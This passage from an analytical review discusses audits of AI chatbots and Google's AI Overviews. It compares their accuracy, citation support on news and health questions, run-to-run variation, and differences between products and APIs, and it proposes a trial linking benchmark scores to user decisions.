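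The BBC had run a similar study a few months earlier. Between the two studies, the share of answers to the BBC's questions that had a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. Some of that fall may be because the questions changed. Coordinating 22 organisations meant choosing the questions further in advance, so fewer were about developing stories, which assistants handle badly.

ChatGPT's default model had already changed from GPT-4o to GPT-5 by the time the study came out in October 2025, and OpenAI and Google have released several newer models since. The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still quoted the 2025 figures.

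A 2026 audit by NPR, the US public broadcaster, and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, used search engines as a baseline for chatbots. *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that the auditors put 30 questions built on foreign propaganda to six chatbots and four search engines. One asked why Ukraine had bombed a monastery in Kyiv that Russia had in fact shelled. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) reports that the chatbots mostly debunked the falsehoods and were less likely than the search engines to spread them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. Loaded questions test only one kind of failure, but the comparison matters because a chatbot can make many mistakes and still mislead fewer people than the search page it replaces.

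### Two audits of Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are model-written summaries that appear above the ordinary search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending searches over 40 days in March and April 2026 and received an Overview for 13.7% of them. A language model, Grok 4.1 Fast, split the Overviews into single claims and compared each claim with the text of the pages the Overview cited.

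Of 98,020 claims, 11.0% lacked support. For 7.0% of all claims, no cited page mentioned the fact; for 2.7%, a cited page contradicted it; and for 1.4%, the cited pages contradicted one another. One Overview described Artemis II as a mission that orbits the Moon, but according to its source the spacecraft would only loop around it. Two annotators rechecked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

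The 11.0% rate may be too high. The team did not read cited pages on Facebook, YouTube and other social platforms, and if all those pages supported the claims, the rate would fall to about 5.3%. The method also failed on weather, because Overviews gave live temperatures and forecasts and the cited pages had changed by the time the team's program collected them. As a result, more than half of the claims about climate and weather counted as unsupported. Half of the searches were about sport, so the sample is weak evidence about questions where errors do harm. The study did not compare Overviews with human-written summaries.

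In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) tested health questions in September 2026 and got a much worse result. They sent Google 3,611 questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of realistic health conversations, and received Overviews for 96.4% of those they could retrieve. A classifier compared each statement with the pages cited for it. After correcting for the classifier's errors, the team estimated that the sources supported 56.7% of the cited statements. Of all statements, 20.8% made a factual claim with no citation. When a parent asked about a child who had bumped their head, the Overview advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

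Xu and colleagues found that 94.8% of claims in health Overviews were supported. Both teams audited the same product within six months, so most of the gap probably comes from what they asked and how they checked. Xu and colleagues had only 74 health Overviews, all for trending searches, whereas the HealthBench questions averaged 44 words. Xu and colleagues accepted support from any page that the Overview cited, while Agnoli and colleagues checked the pages attached to each statement. Google may also have changed the system in between. Given these differences, no single rate of unsupported claims describes AI Overviews.

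Agnoli and colleagues also had GPT-4.1 grade the Overviews against rubrics that physicians had written for each question. The Overviews earned 38.2% of the available points overall, 54.2% of those for accuracy and 21.6% of those for completeness. Some rubrics listed a false or harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the Overviews for those questions contained it.

An Overview's accuracy was unrelated to how well its citations supported it. If that holds elsewhere, citation scores are a poor guide to whether a health answer is right. Measurement error may partly explain the result, because it weakens correlations and the classifier agreed with human coders on only 81% of a sample of statements. The 38.2% is hard to interpret because the team did not use the same rubrics to grade the ordinary search results or a doctor's answer of the same length.

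### Recent events and answers that change

In use, assistants do best on the kind of question that short-answer benchmarks tend to use. In the broadcasters' audit, journalists found significant issues other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and 14% of answers about where Elon Musk is from. The figure was 47% for the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, which kept changing, and 48% for whether Trump was starting a trade war, which calls for interpretation. A benchmark of settled facts therefore tests assistants on the easier questions that people ask.

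Chatbots can also give outdated answers to questions that look settled. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact reports asking leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff marked the repeated answers to 22 questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But some presented old figures or policies as current, and several gave rules for one part of the UK as if they applied everywhere.

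Recent questions improve a test only if the scoring separates good answers from bad ones. Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions*, collected Reddit questions from September 2025 and used a model to summarise the replies to each into a reference answer. They then compared answers from four small open models with these references. All four models scored between 99.1% and 99.5% on a common measure of similarity in meaning, but a separate classifier labelled 86% to 90% of the answers as neither following from the reference nor contradicting it. The similarity measure barely separated the models, and it probably gave high scores to answers merely for being on the same topic.

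Answers can also vary when nothing in the world has changed, because the system finds different pages. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding ChatGPT Citations*, asked 80 questions from Search Arena 20 times each in the ChatGPT web app, using two versions of the model. Between 41% and 45% of the pages that ChatGPT retrieved for a question appeared in only one of the 20 runs. Any two runs of the same question shared about 30% of their combined pages and about 40% of their combined websites.

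Averaging over many questions hides this variation. Suppose an assistant answers each question correctly on 80% of attempts. Its score on a 1,000-question benchmark will be close to 80% each time, so the test looks dependable. But a person who asks the same question twice has a 36% chance of getting at least one wrong answer, if the two attempts are independent.

### The product and the programming interface

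Researchers often test a model through its API, which lets a program send questions and receive answers. This is cheaper and easier to repeat than typing into a website, but the company may run the website with different instructions, search settings or models. Jiang and colleagues measured the difference for citations. They sent the same 80 questions 20 times each to comparable models through OpenAI's API with web search turned on, and collected five pages of Google results for each question. The table shows what percentage of ChatGPT's citations also appeared in each set of results.

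| Source | GPT-5.3, pages | GPT-5.3, websites | GPT-5.5, pages | GPT-5.5, websites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| API citations | 12.3 | 23.3 | 13.0 | 23.9 |
| All sources the API listed | 22.9 | 38.3 | 22.5 | 38.1 |
| Google results | 9.4 | 26.1 | 6.4 | 22.8 |
| API list and Google together | 28.3 | 50.3 | 26.2 | 48.7 |

The API cited only about one in eight of the pages that ChatGPT cited. The study makes this gap look larger than a user would find it, for two reasons. Jiang and colleagues counted some supporting pages that ChatGPT attaches to a reference but may not display separately. ChatGPT's citations also vary from run to run, so a second batch of 20 ChatGPT runs would not have recovered every page either. Comparing two such batches would show how much of the gap comes from using the API rather than from this variation.

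Different pages can support the same answer, so the study is stronger evidence against applying an API's citation scores to the product than against applying its accuracy scores.

Other audits also found that products and APIs behave differently. *Sources of Truth* (2026) compared the two on 1,140 prompts about mental health and found no citations in 19.8% of API answers and 7.3% of product answers. GPT-5.4 mini, the API model compared with ChatGPT, searched the web for only half of its prompts and otherwise answered from memory. The ChatGPT app may run on a different model, so the gap may reflect differences in models as well as interfaces. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) compared a chat website with its API on a set of questions about social bias. Of all the pages cited by either version, the website cited 72% and the API cited 31%, so both cited only about 3%.

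One way around the problem is to test the website itself, as *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) did, partly because websites may filter disinformation more strictly. But a website can change during a study. OpenAI withdrew two of the four ChatGPT settings while Jiang and colleagues were still collecting data, and the site switched to a different model after 14 answers in one session and 16 in another. The settings also differed greatly, with GPT-5.4 Thinking running about 12 searches per answer and the newer of the faster settings running one or two. A score for "ChatGPT" is therefore hard to interpret unless the study reports the date and the setting.

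### What people do with the answers

Errors matter less if readers catch them, but the evidence suggests that many readers don't check the sources. Xu and colleagues cite a randomised field experiment by Agarwal and Sen in which AI Overviews cut clicks on ordinary results by 38% and raised the number of searches that ended without a click by 33%. Users reported no greater satisfaction. People presumably got what they needed with less effort when an Overview was right, but when it was wrong, fewer of them opened a page that could have corrected it. Click counts and satisfaction ratings cannot separate these cases, because someone misled by a confident answer may still be satisfied.

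Another experiment that Xu and colleagues cite used mock search pages and found that reading AI summaries shifted people's attitudes and support for policies, at least in the short term.

Surveys suggest that many people trust AI answers without checking them much. The EBU study quotes BBC research in which just over a third of UK adults, and almost half of those under 35, said they completely trust AI to summarise information accurately. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026), an article in the journalism trade publication Press Gazette, reports that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links. A second Press Gazette article, *New research reveals AI answers only as trusted as the newsbrands* (Reeves, 2026), describes a survey linking trust in AI answers to the news brands they cite. Publishers have an interest in that finding,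 and people's accounts of their own clicking may be inaccurate.

A wrong citation can do damage if readers judge an answer by the name of its source and seldom open the page. When Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had made a Nazi salute, Gemini presented remarks from the broadcaster's satirical programme as fact and linked to a *Telegraph* video that contained none of the information. A listener who trusts Radio France would have had reason to believe the answer but could not have checked it from the link. Search Arena's voters seem to have judged answers by their sources' names too, since they rewarded irrelevant citations almost as much as supporting ones.

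Clicks, attitudes and stated trust do not directly measure the most important outcome, which is whether people make better decisions. Someone who reads that a child must stay awake after a bump on the head may lose a night's sleep or may ring a doctor anyway, and researchers cannot tell which by auditing the text alone.

### Whether any benchmark predicts these outcomes

None of these audits tested whether a benchmark score predicts what happens to users. The closest available comparison comes from spring 2025. Search Arena's voters ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro level with Perplexity's best system, and the two scored almost the same on SimpleQA. In the broadcasters' audit at about the same time, Perplexity had the fewest significant issues and Gemini had by far the most. The two assistants had fairly similar rates of factual problems, consistent with their SimpleQA scores, but neither test's results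 pointed to Gemini's sourcing problems. The comparison is loose because the free Gemini app ran the smaller 2.5 Flash, and its failures may have come from the app.

The defenders' claim that tests rank systems correctly therefore remains plausible for factual accuracy but unproven for other qualities. A simple first step would be to put the same questions to a product and its API on the same days, with the same graders. Agnoli and colleagues have already done the product half by running HealthBench on Google's live site. A matching run through the Gemini API would help separate the effect of the product from the effect of the questions.

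Showing that test scores predict people's decisions would take a randomised trial. Researchers would first score five assistants on the main kinds of test, then randomly assign volunteers to one of them or to ordinary search. Each volunteer would make a decision with a checkable right answer, such as which of two benefits a family can claim under the current rules. The researchers would record the decision, the time taken and whether the volunteer opened a source. They would also plant errors in some answers to measure how often people rely on them, and correct the errors afterwards.

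A trial would need about 1,090 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 75% and 80% correct decisions, or roughly 6,500 people for five assistants and a search engine. A benchmark would pass if its ranking of the assistants matched the ranking by decisions. Five assistants can be ranked in 120 ways, and only five of those either match the benchmark's ranking or differ from it by one swap of adjacent assistants, so a match that close would happen by chance about 4% of the time. The trial would have to finish within weeks, before the companies replaced the models.
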